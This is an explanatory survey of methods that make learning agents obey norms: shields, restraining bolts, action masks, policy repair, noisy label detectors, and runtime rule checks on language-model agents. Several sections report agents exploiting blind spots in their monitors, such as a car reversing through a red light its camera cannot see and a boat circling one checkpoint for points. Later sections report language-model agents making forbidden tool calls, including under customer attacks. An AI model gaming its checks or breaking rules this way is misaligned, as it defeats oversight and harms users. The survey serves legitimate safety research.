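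Suppose gusts follow 10% of the merchant's moves, and θ is 0.05. Passing below the boulder takes two exposed moves, so the merchant stays safe with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the shield blocks the crossing. If gusts follow 2% of moves, the probability is 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.96, and the shield allows the crossing. If the merchant is already below the boulder in the stronger wind, no action has a safety probability above 0.95. East and West each score 0.90 and North scores 0.81, so with κ = 0.01 the shield allows East and West.

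The fallback gives the agent a sensible option when it cannot meet the specification, but the 5% does not limit total risk, because the shield assesses each state without counting risks already taken. The shield allows each crossing in the light wind, but ten crossings together carry a risk of about 33%.

A shield can also miss a danger if its horizon h is too short. In one of Brorholt and colleagues' test environments, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a small risk at each of 100 steps. With a horizon of 75 steps or fewer, the shield let the agent take the risky road, and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe. With a horizon of 100, no episodes were unsafe. A horizon that suits one map may therefore be too short for a map with longer roads.

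### Compiling norms into a specification

A shield needs a formula, and norm bases usually arrive as obligations, permissions and priorities. In their 2022 study of safe reinforcement learning, Neufeld and colleagues first ask whether linear temporal logic could have an operator that means "obligatory". They prove that it cannot:

1. Suppose O(p, q) is a formula for "p is obligatory when q", and is true of exactly the runs that comply with this obligation.
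2. Take a run that complies. O(p, q) is true of it.
3. The negation ¬O(p, q) should then stand for "p is not obligatory when q", which is a permission.
4. Nobody can violate a permission, so the run complies with it too, and ¬O(p, q) is also true.
5. No run can satisfy both a formula and its negation, so there is no such operator.

Besides assuming that some run complies with some obligation, the proof extends the match between compliance and truth from the obligation to its negation in step 4. If we require the match only for the obligation itself, □(q → p) satisfies the requirement. Neufeld and colleagues accept this weaker kind of representation, in which a formula describes the compliant runs without meaning "ought". This largely settles Governatori's disagreement with Alechina, Dastani and Logan, because Governatori doubted that the operator could mean "ought", while the others defended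 using a formula to describe the compliant runs.

Neufeld and colleagues find the description for a whole norm base by going through every possible set of labels. For each set, they use the theorem prover, which reasons in the supervisor's defeasible deontic logic, to derive what is obligatory when those labels hold. If something is obligatory and the prover cannot derive that it is the case, they add the set to a list of bad states. The specification requires that none of these states ever occurs. With the labels *danger*, *wood* and *ore* and a ban on danger, four of the eight sets are bad, and the resulting formula simplifies to □¬danger. The number of sets doubles with each added label, but the computation runs only once, before training.

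The published formula has a flaw that does not show up in this example. For each bad state, it excludes the combination of labels that hold there but ignores the labels that don't. For the duty to wear a helmet when riding, the only bad set of labels is {*riding*}, so the formula becomes □¬riding, which forbids riding even with a helmet. The correctness proof omits states whose labels include a bad set plus other labels. Adding the negation of each absent label gives the correct formula, □¬(riding ∧ ¬helmet).

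Norms about actions need a second pass, because a state's labels don't show what the agent is about to do. At a red light, the first pass finds a duty to stop but no record of stopping, so it lists the state as bad. The second pass adds each action to the facts, one at a time. With *stop* added, the agent complies, so the algorithm takes the state off the list and records stopping as mandatory there. Driving is not a bad state, but adding *drink* makes it one, so the algorithm records drinking as prohibited there. The final formula has to express these actions as changes of state, which loses precision, as in the earlier example of the merchant's wood.

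The method does not work for contrary-to-duty obligations. Neufeld and colleagues prove that the problem the merchant had with the pacifist norms is a general one. A formula can demand full compliance or accept the secondary duty as a substitute, but either way it normally leaves one of the two norms without effect.

They compared the best routes under these formulas with the behaviour of a merchant under the normative supervisor. The behaviour was the same for two versions of the wood norms. In the version that restricted only picking wood up, the merchant kept felling trees because it earned points for that, but left the wood on the ground. For the pacifist norms, only the supervisor produced the intended behaviour, because it can rank violations when it finds no compliant action, while a formula can only be true or false of a run. The comparison did not include a working shield.

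### One condition for each action

In *Pure-Past Action Masking* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024), the designer writes one formula for each action, and the agent may take the action only when its formula is true. This method does not use a game. The formulas refer only to the past. "Yesterday φ", written ⊖φ, means that φ held at the previous step, and "φ since ψ" means that ψ held at some point and φ has held ever since. The mask can evaluate the formulas from the present labels and the truth values of the subformulas one step earlier, so it does not have to store the history.

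A mask can express any restriction that a shield can if it has the same information, including the state of the environment model. It is also much smaller. The size of a shield's automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the specification, while the number of true-or-false inputs a mask adds is proportional to the length of its formulas. These inputs include the labels that the formulas mention, so the agent receives facts that a restraining bolt does not give it, which avoids the main gap in the restraining-bolt proof.

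The saving comes from leaving the planning to the designer. For the water tank, Varricchione and colleagues write

open: level ≤ 93 ∧ (close → ⊖close ∧ ⊖⊖close),
close: level ≥ 4 ∧ (open → ⊖open ∧ ⊖⊖open).

The rule itself now contains the numbers that the shield derived from the pump's behaviour. If a stronger pump delivers 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres can bring the level to 102, and nothing in the mask will reveal the error. A shield's designer would update the model and recompute the limit without changing the original rule.

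Working out such conditions by hand is also error-prone. Suppose the valve opens at 93 litres and the level rises to 95. The first formula now forbids *open*, because the level is above 93, and the second forbids *close*, because the valve has been open for only a second. The controller has no permitted action, although the method assumes it always has one. The limit of 93 should apply only to opening a closed valve. An open valve can safely stay open for another second at levels up to 97.

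A mask needs no such forecasts when a norm concerns the act itself. Varricchione and colleagues tested one on the cocktail party, this time with four guests. The mask permits serving a guest only a kind of item they have not yet had, and never permits serving alcohol to a minor. The masked agent cannot break these rules during training, whereas the agent with a restraining bolt broke them 164.5 times in the median run. The masked agent also learned to complete the deliveries sooner.

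The mask would still work if guests swapped chairs after training. It checks the guest's age at the moment of serving, so it would block the robot from handing wine to the minor, which a robot trained with a restraining bolt would do. The robot might then keep holding the glass because it hasn't learned where else to take it.

A second test, a boat race on a square track, used a mask that would have to be rewritten for a track of another shape. An unmasked agent collected points by moving back and forth over one checkpoint and made no net progress. Another agent, whose mask allowed each direction only after certain checkpoints, reached the maximum score of 100. The mask's formulas contain the track's layout, such as a condition that the boat may go west only if it last passed the southern or eastern checkpoint.

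### Repairing a trained policy

If a new norm arrives after training, there may be no time to retrain the agent. Adam and Eiter (2025), in *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning*, propose altering the old policy as it runs. A policy fix is a new policy that has the smallest total penalty for future violations in the worst case and, among policies that tie, stays as close as possible to the trained agent's ranking of actions. A variant weighs penalties against expected reward instead.

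An exact fix takes too much computation, so Adam and Eiter plan only k steps ahead and consider only the squares within a radius r of the agent. They write the problem in answer set programming, a language in which the programmer states rules and constraints and a solver searches for solutions. One part of the program guesses a sequence of actions, and the other checks it against everything the environment might do. The check has to establish that no possible movement of a frog leads to a violation, whereas an ordinary constraint would test only whether the frog might stay out of the agent's way. If no plan is free of violations, the solver picks one with the lowest penalty, so the agent can keep going.

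The frogs come from *Gardener*, a grid game in which the agent walks to a target and kills any plant or frog it steps on. The agent's trained policy doesn't take either into account. The table shows the average result on ten maps of 100 × 100 squares after Adam and Eiter added a norm against killing.

| Planning | Plants killed | Frogs killed | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 2.80 | 47 ms |
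| 1 step, radius 3 | 2.02 | 1.24 | 284 ms |
| 4 steps, radius 3 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 469 ms |
| 6 steps, radius 3 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 1,438 ms |
| 6 steps, radius 5 | 1.02 | 0.66 | 6,528 ms |

Adam and Eiter point out that the normative supervisor corresponds to planning one step ahead. Looking four steps ahead roughly halves the remaining deaths, while the larger radius mostly adds time. In Pac-Man, one step already prevents most violations, and planning further ahead mainly helps the agent win. In a large maze with four ghosts, the trained policy won 81% of games without norms. Under the vegan norm, it won 76% with one step of planning and a radius of 3, and 88% with six steps and a radius of 5.

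They also applied the method to a network router that decides which data to keep in memory. The new norms required the router not to keep news too long and not to discard government data too soon. In one of five simulations, violations of the news norm fell from 2,352 to 128, though the router answered only 7 requests from memory instead of 10. In another, government data filled the memory, and violations of the government data norm fell only from 95 to 88.

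The planner's rules for how the agent and frogs move apply to any *Gardener* map, and only the facts about walls, plants and starting positions change. But the rules are still a model of that movement, so if frogs began jumping two squares, plans that could kill them would pass the check.

*OFTEN-DEEPRL* (Lopez-Miguel, Adam and colleagues, 2025), where OFTEN stands for "on-the-fly teaching of ethical norms", extends this kind of planning to agents with neural networks and builds the fixes directly into the learned policy. Like policy fixes, the method requires an abstract model and handles only norms that apply at every step, so it cannot handle the merchant's deadline.

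### Comparing the methods in Pac-Man

In 2026, Neufeld and colleagues compared normative restraining bolts with both planning methods in the small Pac-Man maze. They used the figures that Lopez-Miguel and colleagues had reported for the planning methods.

| Method | Norm base | Games won | Average score | Violations per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRB with PPO | Vegan | 89% | 839 | 0.005 |
| NRB with DQN | Vegan | 93% | 869 | 0.009 |
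| OFTEN-DEEPRL | Vegan | 89% | 825 | 0.06 |
| Policy fixes | Vegan | 88% | 793 | 0.19 |
| NRB with PPO | Vegetarian | 88% | 963 | 0.024 |
| NRB with DQN | Vegetarian | 90% | 1,214 | 0.053 |
| OFTEN-DEEPRL | Vegetarian | 88% | 1,139 | 0.03 |
| Policy fixes | Vegetarian | 74% | 900 | 0.05 |

The bolts do clearly better under the vegan norm. Under the vegetarian norms the results are mixed. The PPO agent has the fewest violations but leaves most of the permitted ghosts uneaten, and OFTEN-DEEPRL has fewer violations than DQN but a slightly lower score. The agents with bolts also trained on more games, although each training step is slower with a planner.

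These violation rates come from one maze. In Adam and Eiter's own tests, which used larger mazes, agents with their policy fixes ate between 0.02 and 0.09 ghosts per game under the vegan norm, compared with 0.19 in this maze. Neufeld and colleagues note that ghosts are easier to avoid in a larger maze.

The test also suits the bolts because the norms are known before training and never change. A bolt needs further training to handle a new norm. AIhub's article on the ordered NRB lists this among the weaknesses of the original version. The next table compares the work each method requires after a change.

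| Method | Knowledge of the dynamics | After a new norm | After new dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRB | None if a search finds the penalties | New penalties and retraining | Retraining, and new penalties if the old ones are too small |
| Supervisor | Which moves may cause a violation at once | New rules | New rules for the affected moves |
| Shield | A model of all safety-relevant events | New computation | New model and new computation |
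| Action mask | Whatever the designer puts in the formulas | New formulas | New formulas if they contain forecasts |
| Policy fix | A model for planning | New constraints | New planning rules |

### Shields that learn their model

A designer who lacks a complete model can estimate the rest from the agent's experience. Brorholt and colleagues assume that the designer knows which events are possible but not how likely they are. The agent starts learning behind a very cautious shield while software counts how often each event follows each action. Every 1,000 episodes, the software re-estimates the probabilities and computes a new shield.

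With little data, the software can only estimate a range for each probability. Suppose an action leads to disaster with a probability between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the 30% figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses 10% and allows it. A robust shield can keep blocking an action whose true risk is within the limit, because the agent never takes the action and so never gathers the data to show this. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent choose at random from all actions, including blocked ones, on 5% of its steps, and the shield gives no protection on those steps.

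In the environment with two roads, the final policy was unsafe in 40.1% of episodes without a shield and in none with the adaptive shield, but the shielded agent earned only a little over half the reward. In another environment, where an agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well, the adaptive shield reduced unsafe episodes from 99.2% to 3.9%. With a shield computed from the true probabilities, the rate was similar, at 4.5%, but the agent earned more than twice the reward, so not knowing the model mainly reduced performance here. In an aircraft simulation, however, 8.3% of episodes were unsafe despite a tolerance of 5%, because the robust shield kept the agent on a route it knew and away from unexplored ones that might have been safer.

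Updating the shield more often did not always help. In a world where the agent has to walk around a predator, updating every 250 episodes resulted in 9.7% of episodes being unsafe and a strongly negative reward. Updating every 1,500 episodes reduced the unsafe share to 3.7%, and the reward was positive. Each new shield changes what the agent can do, so the agent has to adapt its policy as if it had entered a different environment.

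Brorholt and colleagues assume that the probabilities are unknown but fixed. They mention other shields that adapt to a changing environment but need the equations that describe it. Their method would react slowly to a change, because it never discards old counts. Suppose the merchant has passed below the boulder 1,000 times without a gust, and then gusts begin to follow 10% of its moves. With a simple frequency estimate, the merchant would have to attempt about 340 more crossings before the estimated risk was high enough for the shield to block the route. By then the wind would have pushed it into danger more than 60 times.

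## Moving the automaton to a new environment: labels and trained policies

Penalties, supervisors and shields all depend on a report of what is happening. The automaton for the market norm responds to *home*, *market* and *sundown*, but it cannot check whether a report of *market* is true. In a simulator, the programmer can read these facts from the game's internal state. Outside a simulator, a detector has to extract them from camera images or other sensor data. A detector that recognises one town's open stalls may miss another town's covered market hall. Each new environment therefore needs its own detectors, or at least a new test of the old ones.

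### Penalties from an imperfect detector

Suppose a detector for *danger* misses 5% of the dangerous squares that the merchant enters and raises a false alarm on 2% of safe ones. In an episode of 100 steps, the merchant spends 4 steps in danger, so it breaks the ban □¬danger four times. On average, the automaton registers 3.8 of these violations and another 96 × 0.02 = 1.92 that never happened, so about a third of the penalties are unwarranted. If the merchant then learns to stay out of danger, it still receives an average of 2 penalties per episode. Anyone who used the same detector to measure compliance would conclude that the merchant still breaks the norm twice per episode.

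The errors also weaken the penalty. With a penalty of r, the merchant loses 0.95r on average for a step into danger and 0.02r for a safe step, a difference of only 0.93r. To get the full effect of a 57.5-point penalty, the designer must raise it to about 61.8 points. The merchant then loses an average of 1.2 points per safe step to false alarms, which makes long routes less attractive even if they are safe.

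Labelling errors do more damage when a norm has a deadline, because one wrong label can change the automaton's state for the rest of the day. Suppose the merchant has 30 steps between leaving home and sunset. The detector for *market* misses 5% of visits and falsely reports one on 1% of other steps, and the other two labels are always right. Over 1,000 days, the merchant reaches the market in time on 800 and is late on 200.

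- On a late day, one false alarm on the road is enough to send the automaton back to *Idle*, and the merchant escapes the penalty. The probability of this is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%, so the automaton misses 52 violations.
- On a punctual day, the merchant receives a penalty if the detector overlooks its visit and no false alarm cancels the duty at one of the other 29 steps. The probability is 0.05 × 0.99²⁹, or 3.7%, which gives 30 unwarranted penalties.

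The automaton reports 178 violations, of which 148 are real and 30 are false alarms. The total is close to the true figure of 200, but the automaton also misses 52 real violations, so it makes 82 mistakes in all. If the same merchant moves to a region where 100 steps pass before sunset, the same detector misses 63% of its late days.

### Errors that an agent can exploit

These calculations assume that errors are independent, but real detectors tend to fail repeatedly in the same places. Suppose there are twenty dangerous squares and the detector always misses the same one, so its miss rate is 5%. The merchant can cross that square on every trip without a penalty, and if the route is profitable, training will teach it to do so. The detector may then miss 100% of the dangerous squares that the trained merchant uses.

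An experiment in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* produced behaviour of this kind. A simulated car had to collect a package and drive home along a road with a traffic light, and it received a delayed penalty for running a red light. Its only camera faced forwards, so a car that reversed into the junction could not see the light. The researchers compared three ways of tracking the automaton's state:

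- Accept the most likely label at each step and move the automaton accordingly.
- Keep a probability for every automaton state and update it at each step, as if each reading were independent of the others.
- Train a neural network to predict the automaton's state from the whole history.

The car that accepted the most likely label often reversed through the junction, even on red. The light was red less than half the time, so the most likely label was always "no violation". With either of the other methods, the car waited for green.

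Treating repeated readings as independent also failed in other tests. A mining robot that gives a spot a 30% chance of containing gold will, after digging there twice, estimate a 51% chance that it has gold. After k digs the estimate is 1 − 0.7ᵏ, although digging again in the same place reveals nothing new. In another test, a cleaning robot had to make sure that three chores were done before it left a house. Each chore had a one-in-three chance of being done already. The robot often wandered outside the kitchen without going in, because its estimate that a given chore was done rose to 98% after ten steps, even if it had done no cleaning.

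The network that predicted the automaton's state from the history did well in every environment. But it learns from examples marked with the true state of one particular automaton, so a new norm would require new examples even in the same environment. The researchers collected 2,000 episodes of such examples for each of the three larger environments. All the agents also received correct rewards during training, so somebody still had to know the true labels at that stage.

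A general-purpose model may provide labels with less effort. In the traffic-light world, the researchers showed OpenAI's GPT-4o a picture of the grid and asked for the colour of the car's cell. Its answers were nearly as useful as those of a network trained for the purpose. However, identifying a cell's colour is easy, and no model can detect a light outside the picture.

### A restraining bolt with doubtful labels

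Verma, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Perfect Observability is a Myth*, build uncertainty into the restraining bolt. Their bolt receives an image, and a separate classifier for each label estimates the probability that the label is true. The bolt treats a label as false if its probability is below 0.5 and as true if it is above 0.5. A label treated as true moves the automaton, but the agent receives a small fixed penalty if the probability is no higher than 0.9. This penalty is usually smaller than the reward for satisfying the formula, so an uncertain success usually still earns a net reward.

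The bolt was tested in a 6 × 6 grid where the agent had to reach a green square while following one of four rules: keep to the edge, avoid the top-right corner, visit that corner exactly once, or visit exactly one of the top-right and bottom-left corners. The agents learned all four. Under the last rule, the classifier for the bottom-left corner never gave a probability above 0.87, so a visit there always incurred a penalty. The agent therefore learned to visit the top-right corner, whose classifier was more confident, although the bolt's reward was the same for both.

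The agent could not follow a fifth rule, clearing the left-hand column in Breakout, even after 2.8 million frames of training. Verma and colleagues judged compliance by inspecting the policies and did not move any agent to another grid.

The same scheme would have a gap if the formula described a violation. An agent would receive an extra penalty for entering a square that the classifier rates 70% likely to be dangerous, which is sensible. But it could cross a dangerous square rated at 40% without penalty, because that square would count as safe.

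### The same sensor on a different map

Even a sensor that works equally well everywhere can become less trustworthy after a move, because the meaning of a positive reading depends on how common the fact is. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, give the example of an office with 108 squares, two of which have a coffee machine. The sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is a machine. When it reports one, the probability that the machine is really there is

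0.99 × 2/108 ÷ (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65.

In an office with 1,000 squares and still two machines, the same calculation gives 0.17. A bolt that accepts labels above 0.5 would respond to the sensor in the small office but reject every reading in the large one. Parac and colleagues found a similar effect when they set such thresholds. When a positive reading was right 80% of the time, a threshold of 0.7 worked well, but 0.9 rejected every label, so the agent learned nothing.

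Their own method keeps the probabilities instead of applying a threshold. It learns a reward machine from noisy recordings while the agent learns a policy. They compared it with the method from *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning*, which treats each reading as correct. In the main tests, they added noise only to the sensors for the first things the agent had to find. The older method did well on most tasks with perfect sensors, but much worse with noisy ones. The new method did almost as well as a hand-written machine on most tasks, even when one positive reading in five was false.

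That is less noise than it may seem, because with two coffee machines among 108 squares, a sensor must be right about 99.5% of the time for four in five of its positive readings to be true. With readings this accurate, agents learned to visit up to three places in order, did worse with four and mostly failed with five.

In another test, Parac and colleagues replaced the artificial noise with simple classifiers trained on data from 1,000 episodes. They rated each classifier by its F1 score, which combines the share of true cases it finds with the share of its reports that are right. The average scores ranged from 0.95 for mail to 0.59 for the squares the agent must not enter. Agents performed below their best with these labels even when they used the correct, hand-written machine.

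The correct machine is not always the best choice when sensors are noisy. When both the coffee and office sensors were noisy, false readings could move the hand-written machine towards its final state before the agent had done anything, and end the episode early. A learned machine that moved towards that state more slowly gave better results.

However, a learned automaton can depend on the layout of the environment it was learned in. Parac and colleagues describe an office that the agent can reach only by way of the coffee machine. Every successful recording therefore includes coffee, so a learner that prefers small automata leaves out the coffee and requires only a visit to the office. In a building with a second entrance, this automaton would reward an agent that arrived without coffee.

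### When the new world lacks the concept

A designer can correct a faulty detector by comparing its output with the true label, but sometimes a label has no counterpart in the new environment. Suppose the merchant moves to a country without markets, where traders sell to passing caravans. Even a perfect detector never reports *market*, so the automaton registers a violation at every sunset that follows a departure from home. In a mine, the sunset label never occurs, so no run can violate the norm. A ban on squares where bandits attack has no effect in a country without bandits, which is harmless unless the country has other dangers that the ban doesn't cover, such as wolves.

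Whether a caravan counts as a market, or wolves count as a danger, depends on what the norm was for, and better sensors cannot detect that. Someone has to decide the norm's purpose and write down what counts, for instance as a constitutive norm of the kind a normative supervisor uses.

The definition of a label can also change while the facts stay the same. A camera that perfectly estimated the age of everyone at a party would still need a new rule for *minor* if the party moved from London to New York, because a 19-year-old may buy alcohol in London but not in New York.

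An easy way to check the labels is to record how often each one is true. If *market* is never true in a thousand episodes, either the detector is broken or there are no markets, and a person has to look at the new environment to find out which.

### Why the trained policy does not move with the automaton

Perfect labels are not enough to make a trained policy comply on another map. Suppose the market lies east of the square (4, 2) on the training map. The merchant learns to go East from there when the automaton is in *Pending*. On a new map, the market lies to the west. *Pending* still correctly indicates that the merchant has an errand outstanding, but the policy sends it East and it misses the sunset deadline. The automaton records only what remains to be done, and the policy learned where to do it from the training map.

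A neural network would produce some action for every square of the new map, but if it was trained only on the old one, nothing in its training taught it how the right action depends on the market's position. Designers can teach it this by including the layout in the network's input and changing the layout between episodes.

A new formula creates a further difficulty because a policy usually receives the automaton's state as an arbitrary number or code that has meaning only within that automaton. State 2 of the market norm, for example, is unrelated to state 2 of a rule about wood. Researchers who want one policy to follow many formulas therefore replace the code with a description of what the agent still has to do.

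### Policies that take the formula as input

*LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses the rest of the formula as that description. After each step, a procedure called progression rewrites the formula to cover only what remains. For example, ◇(red ∧ ◇green), "reach red and then green", becomes ◇green once the agent has reached red. Once the merchant has left home, its duty is roughly ¬sundown U market. Progression leaves this formula unchanged while the merchant is on the road in daylight. If the merchant reaches the market, the formula becomes "true" and the episode ends with a reward of +1. If the sun sets while it is still on the road, the formula becomes "false" and the episode ends with a reward of −1.

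A neural network encodes the remaining formula, and the policy receives this encoding along with the agent's view of its surroundings. Giving the policy the whole formula lets it plan ahead. In one small example, two rooms each contain a blue square. One room also contains a red square and the other a green one, and the doors lock behind the agent. When the task is to reach blue and then red, an agent that looks only for the next goal chooses the wrong room half the time, while an agent with the full formula always succeeds.

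The main tests used a 7 × 7 grid of letters and a plane with coloured zones, both randomly arranged in each episode. In the grid, the researchers drew tasks from about 970 million formulas specifying which letters to visit and which to avoid, so nearly every test task was new. The best agents averaged 0.97 and 0.98, where 1 would mean that they satisfied every formula. They did equally well with sequences twice as long as in training, but their scores fell to 0.64 and 0.57 when the number of sequences to complete in parallel rose from two to three. An agent scores −1 for breaking a formula and 0 for running out of time, so a score of 0.57 means that it broke at most about 22% of the formulas. A norm base grows in a similar way when it gains a norm that applies alongside the others, so the test with more parallel sequences is the more worrying of the two.

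The part of the network that encodes formulas can also be reused in new environments. Vaezipoor and colleagues trained it in an abstract setting with no map, where each action makes one label true, and then used it in the grid and on the plane. The agents still had to learn to move around, but they learned faster.

*LTL-Transfer* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2022) instead reuses pieces of trained policies. It first trains an agent on a set of formulas. Then, from every square of the map, it runs each learned behaviour repeatedly and records which labels the behaviour triggers. This produces a library of skills, each with a condition that holds while the skill runs, a condition that it achieves and a probability of success from each starting square. Given a new formula, the software builds the formula's automaton, deletes every transition that no skill can make safely, and runs the most promising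 skill that remains. If no skill is left, the agent stops.

For example, an agent may have learned to fetch an axe and to fetch wood. A new rule forbids it to touch wood before it has the axe, but its learned path to the axe crosses a square with wood. Following that path would break the rule. Liu and colleagues' agent does not set out for the axe, even though a safe detour exists, because none of its skills guarantees that it will avoid the wood.

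After training on 50 formulas, the agent satisfied more than 90% of 500 new ones on 19 × 19 grids and violated none. The formula encoder from Vaezipoor and colleagues, trained on the same 50, had about as many irrecoverable failures as random actions, though it normally trains on far more formulas. Liu and colleagues also tried their method on Spot, a four-legged robot, in a test area of 25 squares. After training on two tasks, Spot could carry out eight new ones, each of which involved delivering both a book and a bottle of juice in a given order. It did not attempt two other tasks for which it had no safe skills. In all these tests, the agent worked on the same map on which it had built its library. Another map would need new recordings, and usually new skills.

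*DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) combines new formulas with new layouts. Its software finds the paths through a formula's automaton that satisfy the formula, and turns each path into a sequence of labels to reach and labels to avoid. The policy learns from random sequences, with +1 for completing one and −1 for touching a label it should avoid. For a new formula, the agent estimates its chances of completing each sequence and follows the one with the best chances. For example, if the agent may go to either green or yellow but must never touch blue, it can choose yellow when blue lies in front of green.

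On eleven complex formulas in the letter grid and the coloured zones, the new agent succeeded in 90% to 100% of episodes, compared with 14% to 93% for Vaezipoor and colleagues' agent. In a third environment, where several labels can be true at once, the new agent succeeded in 86% to 100% of episodes. It can also follow instructions that never end, such as repeatedly visiting blue and green, which suits norms that never expire.

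The table compares the tests. The scores give only upper limits on violations, because an agent that fails may have run out of time without breaking the rule.

| Method | New in the test | Unchanged | Success | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaezipoor and colleagues, familiar kinds of formula | Formula and layout | Labels, agent | At least 97% | At most 2% |
| Vaezipoor and colleagues, one more parallel sequence | Formula and layout | Labels, agent | At least 57% | At most 22% |
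| Liu and colleagues | Formula | Map, labels, agent | Over 90% | None |
| Jackermeier and Abate, letters and zones | Formula and layout | Labels, agent | 90–100% | At most 10% |

The same random procedure generated the old and new layouts, so they resemble each other. None of these tests used a trained policy on an agent that moves differently, and all of them relied on correct labels. Vaezipoor and colleagues report preliminary success with unfamiliar labels after describing each label by its features instead of by an arbitrary code.

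Parac and colleagues point to newer work by Furelos-Blanco, Pert and others (2026), in which the policy receives the automaton as a graph. They warn that policies of this kind can skip necessary steps or pursue the wrong goal when labels are wrong. They leave the combination of new instructions and noisy labels to future research.

### Following a task and obeying a norm

In all three studies, the agent's only task is to satisfy the formula. An agent that touches a forbidden zone gains at most a shorter route, whereas the merchant can sell the wood it was told to leave alone. The high success rates show that a policy can apply an unfamiliar prohibition in an unfamiliar layout without retraining. If a task reward competed with the prohibition, the policy's compliance would depend on the size of that reward, as it does for any agent that learns from penalties.

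Even without a competing task, an agent can favour a faster route over a safer one. Jackermeier and Abate discount every step and accept a slightly lower chance of satisfying the formula in return for a faster solution. Suppose a safe route takes 80 steps, and a route with a 2% risk of a violation takes 50. With a discount factor of 0.998, and success scored as 1 and a violation as −1 at the end of the route, the safe route is worth 0.998⁸⁰ = 0.852. The risky one is worth (0.98 − 0.02) × 0.998⁵⁰ = 0.869, so the agent takes it. They mention an alternative form of discounting that ignores delay, which would remove this incentive.

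The agent also gets no training in contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply after a norm has been violated. Once the merchant enters a dangerous square, □¬danger becomes "false", the agent receives −1 and the episode ends. It never practises handing over its goods, and it never learns that two violations are worse than one. If the formula accepted handing over the goods as a substitute, the ban on danger would have no effect, as happened with the pacifist merchant.

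Conflicts between norms expose a similar limit. If the only way to the market leads through danger, no run satisfies both norms, and a formula that demands both doesn't specify which to break. Liu and colleagues' agent would refuse to start. Refusing is reasonable for a robot that fetches books, and explains how the agent could leave some tasks undone without a single violation. But a merchant that refuses to leave home violates its duty to reach the market by sunset.

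The method of training one policy on many formulas could be adapted to norms. Training episodes would have to continue after a violation, with automata that reset as in a normative restraining bolt, and training would have to include norm bases that the agent cannot fully obey. The policy would also need the penalty weights or the ranking of the norms as an input, because two norm bases with the same formulas can require opposite behaviour if they prioritise different norms.

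## The same rules over different language-model agents

A reinforcement-learning agent needs special training to follow a rule it has not seen before, whereas a large language model can read the rule in its instructions. However, the language model does not reliably obey it. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 as an agent that acts by calling tools, which are software functions such as "look up order" or "cancel flight". The model made forbidden calls in over 98% of threat episodes when it was not given the policy, and in 13% to 15% when the policy was in its prompt.

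Companies often use a language model as supplied, without training it further. Several groups therefore check each tool call outside the model before the call runs. Researchers can then swap the model and keep the rules, which directly tests whether a norm works with a different model without retraining.

### From a proposed call to an intervention

In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) write each rule in three parts: an event that triggers it, a condition to check and a response. For a bank transfer, the trigger is the agent's plan to send money, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the response is to ask the user. Other possible responses are to stop the task, substitute another action, or tell the model about the problem and let it plan a correction.

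Wang and colleagues wrote rules by hand for three kinds of agent. A programming agent received 750 risky instructions and tried to run code for 422 of them. The rules flagged 333 of these programs. Most of the 89 they missed came from two categories in which the code did not contain the intended bug. Excluding those categories, the rules flagged 91%. Without the rules, a household robot carried out up to 79% of dangerous instructions, depending on the hazard, but it carried out none with them. Its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. In eight driving scenarios, the rules prevented every traffic violation. Checking a condition took less than 3 milliseconds, while the programming agent and the robot needed 10 to 25 seconds per task.

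These results do not show whether a rule still works when the agent or model changes, because each kind of agent had its own rules and the researchers did not vary the model. They measured "generalizability" by counting how many risky cases one rule covered. For example, a rule against pouring liquid onto things that should stay dry prevented 96 cases.

Many company rules depend on what happened earlier. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built a system called Agent-C for such rules. In their example, an agent may open a customer's order only after it has identified the customer and only if the order belongs to that person. Agent-C handles each proposed call as follows:

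1. It adds the call to a record of earlier calls, their results and relevant facts from the database.
2. A logic solver checks whether any continuation of this record could satisfy all the rules.
3. If one could, the call runs. Otherwise the model has to generate another call.
4. After a fixed number of failures, the model receives an error message.

This check looks further ahead than a normative supervisor, but it is more optimistic than a shield because the solver can assume that future tool calls will turn out well. For example, if a rule says that every opened file must later be closed, Agent-C lets the agent open a file even if the closing tool is broken. The agent can then finish with the file still open, in which case Agent-C records an error.

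Some of these rules need only very small automata. *Agentproof* (2026) compiles rules for agent workflows into DFAs, and all 15 practical policies in its evaluation were safety specifications.

### One set of rules under several models

Kamath and colleagues encoded the policies of a simulated online shop and a simulated airline, then enforced them on five language models. The tasks come from τ-bench, a test suite in which another language model plays the customer. "Completed" in the table means the agent finished the task without breaking a rule.

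| Model | Shop: obeyed the rules unaided | Shop: completed, without → with Agent-C | Airline: obeyed the rules unaided | Airline: completed, without → with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 23% | 11% → 42% | 35% | 12% → 39% |
| Qwen3-14B | 31% | 17% → 53% | 31% | 15% → 35% |
| Qwen3-32B | 38% | 26% → 53% | 35% | 17% → 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 77% → 80% | 70% | 42% → 44% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 71% → 74% | 71% | 38% → 43% |

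With Agent-C, all five models obeyed the rules in every run. The check guarantees this if the rules are encoded correctly, so the completion rates are more informative. They rose for every model, and most for the weakest. Part of that gain comes from how completion is defined, since a run with a violation never counts as completed. But without Agent-C, Qwen3-8B obeyed the shop's rules in only 23% of runs, so its completion rate could not have been higher than that. With Agent-C it completed 42%, so Agent-C must have steered some runs to a permitted solution.

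The researchers also wrote 17 tasks for each business in which the customer tries to make the agent do something forbidden. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29% of the shop attacks when nothing restrained it, but no model did so under Agent-C.

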